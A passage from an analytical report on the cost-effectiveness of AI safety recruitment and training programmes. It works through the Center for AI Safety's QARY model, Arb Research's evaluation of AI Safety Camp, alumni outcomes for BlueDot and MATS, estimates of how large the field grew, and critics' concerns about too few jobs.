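The modellers start with an invented programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, graduates in two years and then works until 60 years from now, which makes 58 years of research. Ability, relevance and everything else are set at 1. The calculation is:

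0.02 × 58 years = 1.16 QARYs per student

10 students × 1.16 = 11.6 QARYs

11.6 ÷ 0.2 (the cost in millions of dollars) = 58 QARYs per $1 million

Two percent of ten students is equivalent to 0.2 scientists, so the programme pays $1 million for each scientist it influences. That scientist then works for 58 years.

The same 2% would have become scientists without the programme, but they would have worked on topics that the Center thinks have little to do with safety. The model scores that work as zero, and the whole benefit depends on that score. If half of these scientists would have chosen robustness research anyway, the result would be 29 QARYs per $1 million.

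So far the calculation values research done 58 years from now as highly as research done today. The full model makes research worth 20% less for each year of delay. Applied to the simple case, this gives:

Discounted years = ∫₂⁶⁰ 0.8ᵗ dt = (0.8² − 0.8⁶⁰) ÷ (−ln 0.8) ≈ 0.64 ÷ 0.223 ≈ 2.9

Discounting future work by 20% a year reduces the 58 years to 2.9 and the result from 58 QARYs per $1 million to 2.9, so this one assumption lowers the estimate twentyfold. The result would be 7.7 at 10% a year and 1.4 at 30%, a rate the modellers also found plausible. At 20%, an entire career that starts today is worth only about four and a half years of present work, and half of that comes from roughly the first three years.

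The modellers chose a high rate because new research topics often grow exponentially, which gives people who arrive early far more influence. They suggested that the study of what happens inside AI models might now have 20% more researchers if it had begun a year earlier. They added that someone who expects fast AI progress would use an even higher rate.

They also acknowledged the opposite view, that the most useful safety work needs more advanced models and better concepts than exist yet. Someone who holds that view might prefer later research to earlier, and would value a programme for teenagers much more. The argument from exponential growth also seems to apply better to people who start a research topic than to the average graduate who joins one years later.

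### Results for the student programmes

The full model covers four student programmes and, for comparison, two ways of paying for research directly:

| Programme | Cost | Cost per student | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | about $2,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a research scientist for one year | $500,000 | – | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | about $2,300 | 50 | 140 |
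| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | – | 8.7 | 35 |
| ML Safety Scholars summer course | $330,000 | about $6,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9 million | about $80,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The costs per student come from an early step of the model, which assigns 1.16 QARYs to every student. Atlas gets 130 QARYs at that step, which implies about 112 students, close to the 111 who attended its first summer.

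The research stipends at the top of the table paid undergraduates to do research once they had found a place on a machine-learning safety project. They are separate from the organiser stipends that caused so much argument in 2022. Any pay for people running a student group belongs in the group's $350,000, so the figure of 340 is not evidence for or against paying organisers.

The stipends did well on every factor, but the programme was tiny. A budget of $50,000 supports about 24 students, so spending $1 million at the same amount per student would require nearly 500 undergraduates with suitable projects and supervisors. The additional students would probably be less promising.

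Atlas came last because it cost so much per student. In the model, each Atlas student would produce slightly more than each member of the student group (0.38 QARYs against 0.32) but cost about 35 times as much. To match the group's output per dollar, an Atlas student would have had to produce roughly 30 times as much as estimated. For 112 students, the smaller scholarships that Atlas offered in 2023 would save about $4.5 million. If nothing else changed, that would raise the result to between 9 and 10 QARYs per $1 million, which would still leave Atlas last.

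Atlas also had aims beyond technical AI safety research, and the model does not count any benefits from them. A philanthropist who wanted to help gifted teenagers do ambitious things in general could reasonably ignore the 4.7 figure.

ML Safety Scholars was the Center's own course, so its poor result does not suggest that the Center favoured its own work. The modellers thought the course did little to change what participants would later work on. The Center had already replaced it with another introductory course that it expected to be more cost-effective.

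Much of the student group's good result comes from PhD students, who soon begin producing research. Before adjustments for timing, productivity and people leaving AI, the estimates were 2,800 QARYs per $1 million for the group and 18,000 for the research stipends. The adjustments divide the group's figure by about 20, the figures for the stipends and the summer course by about 50, and Atlas's by about 70. The group ranks first among the four student programmes at very high discount rates and ties for last at very low ones.

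The group is also hypothetical, combining features of the expensive, intensive groups at Harvard, MIT and Stanford. The modellers counted only the students who would be new to the group that year, about a third of participants. The typical group in Open Philanthropy's organiser fellowship had far less money and probably fewer doctoral students in machine learning, so the modellers' figure of 140 is weak evidence about such groups.

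### The comparison with paying a scientist

A funder deciding between recruitment and research would first compare the 140 for the student group with the 170 for the scientist. The two figures are nearly equal, but the 170 depends on how good the scientist is.

The modellers assumed that a $500,000 grant would move a scientist for one year from irrelevant work to research on trojans, which has a relevance of 10. They also assumed that this scientist was ten times as able as the average machine-learning researcher. Multiplying one year by these two factors gives 100 QARYs, which small deductions for timing and productivity reduce to 84.

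With a scientist of average ability, the same grant produces 8.4 QARYs, or about 17 per $1 million. The student group would then be about eight times as cost-effective as direct funding, and even the summer course would be slightly more cost-effective. The PhD student also has ten times average ability in the model, and with average ability the student's figure would fall from 35 to 3.5, below Atlas. The group and the scientist are equally cost-effective when the scientist is a little over eight times as able as average.

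There is some reason to treat the scientist differently from the students, because a grantmaker can read an established researcher's publications, while nobody can predict with much confidence which undergraduates will turn out to be exceptional. The modellers made roughly this point about students, so they kept the average ability in each programme close to 1. But a tenfold advantage requires a funder who can reliably find very unusual people and persuade them to leave their current work. One reader looked for the factor of ten in the published code, found that the ability settings were all equal to 1, and asked where the factor came from.

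The model also assumes that the scientist would have done nothing useful for safety without the grant, which tends to overstate the benefit of direct funding. But it assumes too that the scientist returns to irrelevant work as soon as the money runs out, which tends to understate the benefit, since some people who spend a year on a topic stay with it.

The discount also matters here because it barely reduces the value of research done this year. Without any deductions for timing or productivity, the scientist would score 200 QARYs per $1 million and the student group 2,800. Someone who accepts the Center's weights but values research in 2023 and 2033 equally should therefore much prefer the group, even to a scientist of ten times average ability.

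### Where the inputs came from

The modellers called their assumptions "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone". Most came from practitioners who had thought about them only briefly. The modellers then adjusted these estimates to make them consistent with one another and to reconcile the practitioners' views with those of the Center's staff. They sometimes changed the definition of a quantity after someone had estimated it.

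The modellers asked Atlas's main organisers for help, but the organisers were too busy. To compensate, the modellers leaned towards optimism where they were very unsure about outside programmes. For example, they assumed Atlas students were much more likely than other students to become valuable researchers without a PhD. Pessimistic guesses therefore probably don't explain why Atlas came last.

The relevance of different topics is the most contentious input. The modellers noted that two plausible views of it could produce final benefits that differ a thousandfold. Someone who regards trojans research as a distraction would score both the scientist and many of the alumni at about zero.

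The modellers also varied less contentious inputs and found that the results changed surprisingly little. But some of these tests were mild. The one for job prospects raised or lowered a graduate's chance of getting a research job by about a third, which could hardly have changed the results by much more than a third. An organiser who doesn't know whether 1% or 5% of students will become scientists faces a fivefold uncertainty.

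Publishing the code improved on Open Philanthropy's private estimates for student groups, because critics can change the discount or the scientist's ability and run the Center's model again. The modellers also invited people with other views to propose their own models.

### AI Safety Camp and the search for a counterfactual

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that spend a few weeks or months on a research project. It began in 2018, before the surge, and by early 2024 most of it ran online and part-time. It still received some of the surge funding. Its organisers wrote in *Funding case AI Safety Camp* that some of its past grants came from FTX money, and that after FTX collapsed they froze $255,000 in case the bankruptcy administrators claimed it.

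The organisers of AI Safety Camp paid Arb Research $10,000 to evaluate it. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, who wrote the study, disclosed that Arb's two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were alumni of the camp with friends in the community. Holton, who did the investigation, had no connection with the camp, though the directors and the organisers could comment before publication. In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, the organisers' appeal for donations, one of them conceded that this was enough reason to be somewhat sceptical of the results.

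Holton had expected almost everyone to be heading into AI safety already. Arb looked up the careers of 101 people who had attended the camp's fourth, fifth and sixth editions, all held online. Of these, 48 had published something on AI or AI safety. A programme that reported only its conversion rate might have given that figure, nearly half, as its result.

Arb then found 21 people who had published nothing in the area before the camp but had published something afterwards, not counting the camp project or work that grew from it. To be more conservative, Arb removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might well have moved into safety without help. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly redirected.

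Arb thought that Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research, was typical of the eight, and that Alex Mallen, by then at the research group EleutherAI, was the most impactful.

The drop from 48 to eight shows how far a headcount of successful alumni can overstate a programme's effect. Arb, which looked at the people one by one, was left with a sixth of them, somewhat more than the tenth that 80,000 Hours guessed for BlueDot Impact's courses.

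Arb's filter could still undercount or overcount the people who entered AI safety because of the camp. It excluded experienced machine-learning researchers, some of whom may have switched to safety because of the camp. It included complete beginners, but anyone who applied to AI Safety Camp was already interested in the field and might have found another way in, as Arb acknowledged. Counting publications also leaves out people who became engineers, policy staff or founders.

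A comparison group would have helped to estimate the camp's effect on beginners. The camp received 219 to 229 applications for each of its 2022, 2023 and 2024 editions, and only about 130 people took part in the 2024 edition. Arb could have searched for publications by unsuccessful applicants, as it did for participants. Hardly anyone in the field has made such a comparison. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a later audit of 17 programmes, found that none had published a comparison group, and that the ones discussing the counterfactual relied on asking participants.

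### What participants said

Arb also surveyed participants from all the camps, and about a tenth of them (24 people) replied. Four (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start work in AI safety. Another eight said it had given them a nudge but that they were already heading that way.

People with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer a survey about it, so 17% is probably too high. If the camp made no difference to anyone who did not reply, the share is four out of 249, or 1.6%. Arb thought the 7.9% from its own tracking was more reliable than either figure, and estimated a 70% chance that a future camp would convert 5 to 10% of its participants.

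That confidence seems about right for a sample this small. Even if Arb judged every case correctly, eight successes out of 101 would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%.

One alumnus said the main benefit had been encouragement and a sense of permission to try research, and guessed that about a quarter of his cohort had needed that. He thought the effect would be far stronger in person, but tracking only the online camps cannot show whether it is.

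### From participants to dollars

Arb calculated a cost per researcher from the conversion rate by assuming a camp of about 100 people. The organisers had proposed budgets of about $60,000 to $300,000 a year.

| | 10% converted | 5% converted |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 budget | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 budget | $30,000 | $60,000 |

Arb put most weight on the middle of the range, $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. Using the larger budget and the most pessimistic reading of the survey, 1.6%, would give about $190,000 per researcher. Using the smaller budget and counting all 21 people who first published after the camp would give about $2,900.

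The lowest estimates may combine costs and results from different kinds of camp. The organisers' $58,000 budget for the smaller version paid two people for four months to get the teams started, with no continuous support afterwards. Arb's data don't show that such a camp would convert people as often as the earlier ones. The organisers planned the $313,000 version for about 160 people rather than 100, so at a conversion rate of 5 to 10% it would cost roughly $20,000 to $39,000 per researcher. AI Safety Camp later sought $126,000 to cover the basic costs of its 12th edition, which would be about $13,000 to $25,000 per researcher with 100 participants and the same conversion rates.

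The camp had also changed since the editions that Arb tracked. Those editions averaged about 34 tracked participants, while the ninth had 130. The camp also relied much more on the people who proposed and led the projects. Oliver Habryka, who had considered the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, found most of the new project leads and their research directions unexciting and much weaker than in earlier years. He thought well of the fund's past grants to the camp but was not comfortable using old results to predict new ones, as Arb had done.

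Arb found no comparable estimates for programmes such as MATS, so it used the Long-Term Future Fund's grants database for comparison. A year's grant for someone to train in AI safety cost $53,000 on average. Even if every such grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have worked in the field, the camp's cost per researcher would be similar or lower, since only Arb's most pessimistic estimate for the camp, $60,000, is above that average.

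But the camp and a training grant often pay for different parts of the same career. One alumnus described leaving a job, spending four months studying and working on a camp project, attending two phases of MATS and then getting funding for well over a year of independent research. Even if the camp was essential, $30,000 would be only a small part of what funders spent to get that person established.

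Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to Arb's comparison for a related reason. He said that MATS mainly speeds up people who might have entered the field anyway. He thought each programme should be judged by how well it moves people on to the next stage. One of the camp's organisers disagreed that there is a fixed sequence of stages, because people arrive with very different experience and some come back to lead projects.

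### Who pays the new researcher

The camp's low cost is a reason to fund it only if the new researchers then find work. Arb estimated from the same database that an existing researcher cost the fund $80,000 a year. For this comparison, it put the cost of producing a new researcher at about $40,000.

Suppose a funder has $240,000. It can pay three existing researchers for a year, or it can pay two and spend the remaining $80,000 to bring two new researchers into the field. If a university, government or company then employs the new researchers, four people are working in the field instead of three, and the funder doesn't have to pay for the newcomers' later research. If nobody employs them, two people are working and two are looking for funding.

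The same funder could pay the newcomers the following year, but they would then compete with its other grantees, so the gain would be only the difference in value between their projects and the ones they displace. A reader pointed out that a strong newcomer displaces the weakest project that would otherwise be funded, rather than the second-best one, and Arb agreed. An excellent new researcher can therefore add a lot even when money is short, while an average one may add almost nothing.

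Arb concluded that a funder with more money than good projects should help create new researchers, while one short of money may do better to support established people. It could not determine whether people or money was scarcer. Many research questions had nobody working on them, but a shortage of either could explain that. Holton guessed that new researchers were worth slightly more to the field than additional funding for existing ones, partly because some would bring in outside money. A few months earlier, the Long-Term Future Fund had been unable to fund many of its existing applicants.

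Arb also counted all researchers equally in its estimate, regardless of quality, because it saw no reliable way to judge the value of work in AI safety. Lucius Bushnaq, a survey respondent whom Arb considered the most impactful of those who called the camp pivotal, worked at Apollo Research. By the organisers' count, five other alumni also worked there, including Marius Hobbhahn and his co-founder. If the camp was pivotal for even one of the founders, that could easily have been worth more than several of its other successes combined.

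### The camp in the Center's units

A reader suggested comparing the camp with the programmes in the Center's model, so Holton made a rough conversion of its results into QARYs. If a new researcher costs $30,000 and produces ten QARYs, the camp yields 333 QARYs per $1 million, about the same as the undergraduate research stipends.

Another reader objected that this was far too high, because the Center counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist and, at its 20% discount rate, no career can add up to ten discounted years. Holton then assumed that half the new researchers became scientists, ignored the other half, and counted ten years of work as 4.5 discounted years, which reduced the result to about 75. He added that a three-year delay before they started would halve it to about 38.

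That last figure puts the camp between the summer course, at 19, and the student group, at 140. But it is based on a cost of $30,000 per researcher, and Arb's full range is $6,000 to $60,000. The result is 190 at the lowest cost and 19 at the highest, so the camp could be better than paying the Center's exceptional scientist or no better than the summer course.

Arb's figures also lower the estimated cost of direct research. The Center's model uses a cost of $500,000 for a year of a scientist's work, while the Long-Term Future Fund was paying about $80,000. At that price, even a scientist of average ability would produce about 105 QARYs per $1 million instead of 17, which is not far below the figure for the student group. But $80,000 is closer to what junior independent researchers earn than to a scientist's salary at an AI company, and many of those researchers would probably count as less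 than a full scientist in the model.

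## Where participants went: career tracking and the size of the field, 2022 to 2026

Arb's study followed alumni of a camp that was not part of the surge. BlueDot Impact and MATS have published figures on their own participants from 2022, when spending peaked.

### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact received 450 applications for its 2022 AI alignment course and made 342 offers. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* compares what those 342 people were doing before the course and about two years later. Staff judged from CVs and application forms that 18 (5%) were already working on AI safety. They then searched alumni's online profiles, websites and blogs for signs of work motivated by AI safety, sent out a survey in January 2024, and counted 123 people working on it roughly full-time. BlueDot Impact announced the result in May 2024 as a rise from 5% to 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%.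 It did not give the survey's response rate or define AI safety work more strictly.

The course can account for at most about 105 of the 123 people, and BlueDot claims far fewer. When they applied, 85 of the 105 already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 were planning a different career or had no plans. BlueDot believes that most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course, and that the course helped the 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them.

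Those 20 people are 5.8% of everyone who got an offer, close to the 7.9% that Arb found for AI Safety Camp. BlueDot's estimate could be too low or too high. Some of the 85 may have exaggerated their interest on the form, and some of the 20 might have entered the field anyway after ChatGPT came out.

Of the 324 people who were not yet in the field, 105 (32%) entered it. If only 20 of them needed the course, the other 85 (26% of the 324) would have entered without it. BlueDot had application forms from the 108 people who got no offer, so it could have checked its estimate by looking them up in the same way. If, for example, 20% of them had entered the field, the gap of 12 percentage points would amount to about 40 people. The true effect would probably be smaller, because BlueDot presumably offered places to the more promising applicants.

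Some people who got an offer may not have taken the course. In 2022 BlueDot could not tell who attended each session or did the reading, so someone who dropped out after a week and later joined a safety team would count as a success. BlueDot has since started recording attendance.

The course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 people. That is £1,400 for each of the 105 and £7,500 for each of the 20. If "most of the 20" means only 11, the second figure rises to about £13,700, still much less than the average of $53,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund paid for one person's year of training.

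These cost figures leave out any benefit from the 85 people who may have entered the field sooner because of the course. If it saved each of them six months, it added about 42 years of work. At the Center for AI Safety's discount rate, a career is worth about four and a half years of present work, so the 20 careers come to 90 years and the time saved adds nearly half as much again. With 30-year careers and no discount, the 20 careers come to 600 years and the time saved adds only about 7%.

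### MATS alumni

MATS took people who were further along and gave them a research mentor. In the first half of 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One was working on capabilities, as were two others who replied too late to be included in the published statistics.

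Of the respondents, 56 (78%) worked on alignment. The response rate implies about 157 alumni. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 85 who did not reply worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably below 78%, because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

MATS did not report how many of these alumni had worked in the field beforehand, so even the size of the increase is unknown. Many were probably already committed to the field. The stipend in summer 2023 was $4,800 a month, and 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without it. This fits Ryan Kidd's view that MATS mainly speeds up people's careers.

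The survey also groups together people from before and after the FTX collapse. A comment on McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) gives a figure of about 31 fellows for the summer 2022 programme, which would be a fifth of the alumni.

MATS (2026), a more recent survey with replies from 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025, contains even less about the early cohorts. Its table of results by cohort covers 106 people and starts with the fourth programme, in summer 2023. At most 17 respondents came from earlier programmes, and the survey gives no separate results for them. Of the ten respondents from summer 2023, nine worked at AI safety organisations and seven had published something.

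MATS treats these results as an upper bound for the same reason. The reported share of each cohort working at AI safety organisations is also inconsistent, at 83 to 100% in the table but 50 to 80% or more in the accompanying text.

When it advertised its summer 2026 programme, MATS said about 80% of all alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, but it did not explain how it had counted them. In an earlier notice, MATS gave the same figure for people who had graduated before 2025 and said more than 200 alumni were at AI companies, the UK government's AI Security Institute and research organisations.

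In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay, an outsider, reached a similar result. Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and about 80% were still working in AI safety. Clay extracted the data with AI tools, judged by eye who was still working in AI safety, without a formal definition, and advised readers to treat the result as a rough indication. People who have left the field may also be less likely to list an AI safety fellowship on their profile, so the method may miss some of them.

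Averages can hide the difficulty some participants have finding work at first. According to MATS, 17% of participants in its spring 2024 extension had not found a job by December, and 22% were doing a PhD.

BlueDot accepted three quarters of its applicants for an introductory course, while MATS admitted people who were ready to try research, so the gap between BlueDot's 36% and MATS's 78% is not evidence that MATS was twice as effective. If 70% of MATS alumni would have entered the field anyway, the programme added eight percentage points, not much more than the six that BlueDot claims.

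Adding up the alumni of different programmes would also count some people more than once. In Clay's data, 139 of the 647 people had done at least one other fellowship. Nine had moved directly between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and another seven between MATS and ARENA, a programme that teaches machine-learning skills.

### Student groups, bootcamps and retreats

Individual careers give some idea of where members of the Harvard AI Safety Team went. As a student, Adam Kaufman had assumed that superintelligent AI would not arrive in his lifetime. He joined the team's reading group, where he made most of his close friends, and met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research at one of its retreats. He then did MATS at Redwood, took time off from Harvard, and has worked at Redwood since. Gabriel Wu, the team's later director, went to OpenAI.

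Bergal collected these stories and also traced careers that began at small retreats and bootcamps. Max Nadeau got a job teaching at Redwood's bootcamp through the Impact Generator workshop and now makes technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving. Rachel Weinberg met someone at the same workshop who later took over a struggling futurism conference. Weinberg helped run it and went on to found The Curve, an AI conference.

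Aric Floyd thought the resources spent on each person at Icecone were "kind of absurd", but took them as a sign that AI risk was worth thinking about seriously. Floyd left fairly convinced that it was worth pursuing as a career.

Bergal picked these stories by hand. To find a conversion rate for the Harvard and MIT groups, an evaluator would need to look up all of the roughly 130 people who enrolled in autumn 2022, including the 70 or so who stopped coming. That should not be expensive, since Arb charged $10,000 for its whole evaluation of AI Safety Camp, less than 1% of the $1.17 million grant that the Harvard and MIT groups' parent organisation received in 2024. The same follow-up would be useful for MLAB and the Global Challenges Project.

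### Papers and new organisations

By 2026, MATS counted more than 200 papers by its participants, up from about 115 in 2025. The papers had over 12,300 citations. These figures are not broken down by cohort. Many of the papers were co-written with mentors, who might have written something similar with other collaborators.

The 2024 survey, which is closer to the period of the surge, found that 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS, most often as a LessWrong post. When MATS asked about its own contribution, 78% said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This is weak evidence, because "possibly" covers almost any degree of doubt. Answers about timing were more specific. 10% thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months.

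Apollo Research is the clearest result from the early cohorts. Marius Hobbhahn attended MATS in early 2023 and says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist" without it, because it gave him time to develop a research agenda and introduced him to some of his first staff. By 2025 Apollo had about 19 people, roughly as many as BlueDot thinks its 2022 course added to the field.

The comparison makes Apollo look somewhat better than it should, since many of its staff would presumably have worked on AI safety elsewhere. MATS also deserves only part of the credit for Apollo, because Hobbhahn also thought an earlier grant from the Long-Term Future Fund had been very important, Apollo's first money came from philanthropists, and AI Safety Camp counts both founders among its alumni.

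MATS says about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Besides Apollo, it names Timaeus, which had about eight people in 2025, and the much smaller Simplex. Returns this uneven make a programme's average unreliable. If one person in 150 founds an organisation the size of Apollo, a cohort of 30 will usually include no such founder, and an evaluator who studies only that cohort will underrate the programme.

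A larger field should produce more papers, but not necessarily in proportion. In 2022 Stephen McAleese fitted a formula to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research:

Authors with X posts = C ÷ X^2.3

In the formula, C is the number of authors with one post. If C is 80, about 16 authors have two posts and six have three. Doubling C doubles every group and therefore the total number of posts. But this assumes the newcomers include as many prolific authors as the existing field does. A recruitment drive could bring in mostly people who publish once and stop. McAleese cautioned that more posts need not mean faster progress.

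### How large the field became

McAleese has counted the field twice with broadly the same method. He lists organisations, then estimates how many full-time workers each one has from its website, its publications and similar sources. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, found nearly three times as many people as in 2022:

| | 2022 | 2025 | Implied yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
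| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical, such as policy and advocacy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

McAleese's own growth rates, from curves fitted to data from 2010 to 2025, are much lower, at 21% for technical workers and about 30% for non-technical workers.

Part of the difference comes from how McAleese reconstructed the past. The 2025 model assumes that every organisation has had its present size since it was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it started. One reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the whole field. The model has about 50 for that year, which McAleese agreed was too high. Inflating the early years makes later growth look slower. In 2022 he instead assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from nothing, and estimated that the number of technical researchers was growing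 by 28% a year.

The two counts also cover different organisations. Ten non-technical organisations on the 2025 list, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, existed by 2021 but were not on the 2022 list. They account for 107 people, more than a quarter of the apparent increase of 400. The estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence rose from 4 to 25. A staff member there commented on the EA Forum copy of McAleese's analysis that perhaps only a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

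The change of method may hide some growth in technical work. The 2022 total of 277 included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers, doctoral students and MATS participants. The 2025 list has no such category. If those 80 are left out of the 2022 total, the number of technical workers tripled instead of doubling. The 2025 count would also leave out most of the 29% of MATS respondents who did independent research.

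Academics are probably missing from the count too. A technical researcher commenting on the EA Forum copy thought McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, and that many others worked on the subject without using the label. Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept rising as he discovered groups that had already existed in those years. If that pattern continued, the 2025 figure was too low by 50 to 100%.

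Other estimates for 2022 vary even more. In December 2022, 80,000 Hours replaced its figure of 300 with a higher one. According to *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, the increase came from better estimation, with hardly any real growth. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) combined three methods. One gave an average of 580 technical workers, with a range from 125 to 1,848, and another, based on McAleese's own list, gave 267. If the estimate of 580 is right, the field already had almost as many technical workers at the end of 2022 as McAleese found in 2025.

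Safety staff at the AI companies are particularly hard to count from outside. McAleese put the combined number of technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at 85, which readers thought was too low. Olson (2026) roughly estimated in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people working on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean at most a few hundred people.

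### Did growth speed up?

In March 2022, Zabel wrote that she would become much more pessimistic about her team's work if the growth of the effective altruist and longtermist community did not pick up within a year or two. Nobody can settle this with McAleese's headcounts, because a model that gives organisations a constant size cannot date a change in their hiring. The years in which organisations started are more reliable. Counting the entries in his 2025 lists gives:

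| Year of foundation | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019, yearly average | 2 | about 3 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 2 |

The founding rate of new technical organisations rose sharply in 2021, before most of the surge money could have prepared anyone to run one, and it stayed high afterwards. Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center were all founded that year by people who had been in the field for some time. For non-technical organisations, the increase came mainly in 2023 and 2024, after the release of ChatGPT.

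The table probably exaggerates the change. Someone compiling a list in 2025 will easily find organisations that are still running, but may never hear of one that opened in 2017 and closed in 2019. Only three of the 69 technical entries have a closing date.

When McAleese extended his 2022 trend to 2025, it predicted 484 technical workers, but his new count was 604, or 25% more. Much of the difference comes from a more complete list rather than faster growth. MATS, Constellation, the Stanford Center for AI Safety and a research group at the University of Wisconsin account for 68 of the 120 extra people. All four had started by 2021, but he had not listed them separately in 2022.

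Even if growth did accelerate, the recruitment programmes would be only one possible cause. ChatGPT made the subject famous in late 2022, governments responded by opening institutes, and AI companies were also hiring. The UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and their American counterpart had about 135 people on McAleese's 2025 lists, nearly a fifth of the 700 workers added since 2022.

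These causes are hard to separate because they depended on one another. A government institute creates jobs but needs suitable people to fill them. If such people were as scarce as Zabel thought, the programmes that trained them deserve part of the credit for what the institute achieved. If good applicants were plentiful, the institute would have grown just as fast without those programmes by hiring other people.

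If all 105 alumni of BlueDot's large course who entered the field are among McAleese's 700 additional workers, they would make up 15% of the field's growth. BlueDot credits the course with bringing in 20 of them, who would make up 3%.

Some of the field's growth is in the organisations that recruit for it. McAleese's technical list includes 20 people at MATS, 18 at Constellation, 10 at the London Initiative for AI Safety and related programmes, and 5 at Harvard's student team, together almost 9% of the technical total. Some of them do research, but many run programmes for others, so a funder who used the total to judge whether recruitment worked would be counting some recruiters as results of recruitment.

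Zabel's test was not about AI safety workers. The early signs on her measure were bad, though the decline in effective altruist activity after FTX collapsed may have had little to do with her grants. Her deadline also passed in March 2024, when many people who had started a course in 2022 were still at university.

AI safety may also no longer rely on effective altruism for recruits. Bergal thinks that many more of the people now doing important work came through the movement before 2023, and that newcomers today more often encounter AI safety directly. If so, some of the growth Zabel hoped for happened outside the community she had proposed to watch, partly through courses and fellowships her team funded.

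## Objections from 2023 on: too few jobs, recruits to AI companies, damage to the community

The number of new AI safety workers measures success only if those people find useful work and do more good than harm. From 2023 on, critics questioned both conditions, arguing that the field had too few jobs for its recruits, that some recruits ended up accelerating AI development, and that easy money and fast growth had damaged the community's judgement.

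### Too few jobs and mentors

In 2023, soon after founding Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn argued that AI safety was wasting able people because too few organisations could employ them. Apollo had just started hiring, and he thought its applicants alone could staff a handful of new organisations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood were rejecting people he thought someone should clearly hire. Even training programmes such as MATS and MLAB turned away applicants who could have contributed.

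Hobbhahn guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The low figure covers people who could contribute within a month of starting a job, and the high one includes those who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor. He had no solid method and could not publish the hiring data behind his guess. He also admitted that, having just started an organisation, he would naturally see a need for more of them. But others had the same impression. One reader taking a BlueDot course said fellow students had applied for jobs with more than 100 applicants, and sometimes more than 500.

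Many of the people without jobs did independent research on short grants, which Hobbhahn considered a stopgap. Such work put off people with families or established careers and, in his experience, more women than men. AI safety organisations could also pick people who were useful from the first day, which he took as a sign of an unhealthy field, since most industries expect new employees to contribute little for the first few months.

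If he was right, an extra recruit was worth much less than the cost-per-researcher estimates suggest, because an average newcomer who found a job would mostly displace someone just as good. Recruitment would still help if it brought in someone much better than the rest, or someone who created jobs.

Readers disagreed about what kept employers from hiring more people. One blamed a lack of funding, noting that the Center for AI Safety was not hiring and that fewer than half of the latest MATS participants had received funding for independent research. The reader later said they were no longer sure of this, because it was unclear how much good the organisations would do with more money.

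Ajeya Cotra, who was responsible for Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants, wanted to spend more, but nobody else there worked mainly on those grants. She started making them in November 2022, spent the first few months on applicants affected by FTX's collapse, and put off open calls because she could not have handled all the applications. Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's career development or doctorate, because new organisations with inexperienced founders often ran into complications. It was therefore easier to get funding to train a researcher than to start an organisation that would employ one. This is stronger support for Hobbhahn's argument than his own impressions, because it comes from the field's largest funder and explains how the imbalance could arise.

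Hobbhahn also thought the field should grow much faster, tenfold every two years. In his view, if making advanced AI safe was about as hard as building the atomic bomb or landing on the moon, the field might need hundreds of thousands of people, about a thousand times as many as it had. McAleese's headcounts imply that the field grew 40% a year from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, tenfold growth would take almost seven years.

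The comparison with the moon landing is weak. When Kidd made a similar calculation in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research called it too wacky to be very informative. Shlegeris thought that only about 2,500 scientists and engineers had worked at Los Alamos, and that most of the others on the Manhattan Project were purifying nuclear material. Another reader pointed out that some research has to happen in sequence, so adding people would not make it much faster.

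In May 2023, MATS acknowledged that the shortage of jobs was a real concern. Three of its alumni had started teams or organisations that could hire others, and it expected new employers and funders to enter the field as interest in AI grew. It also counted alumni who returned to universities or industry as successes if they did more safety-relevant work there or gained skills for a later safety job.

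### Whether the shortage lasted

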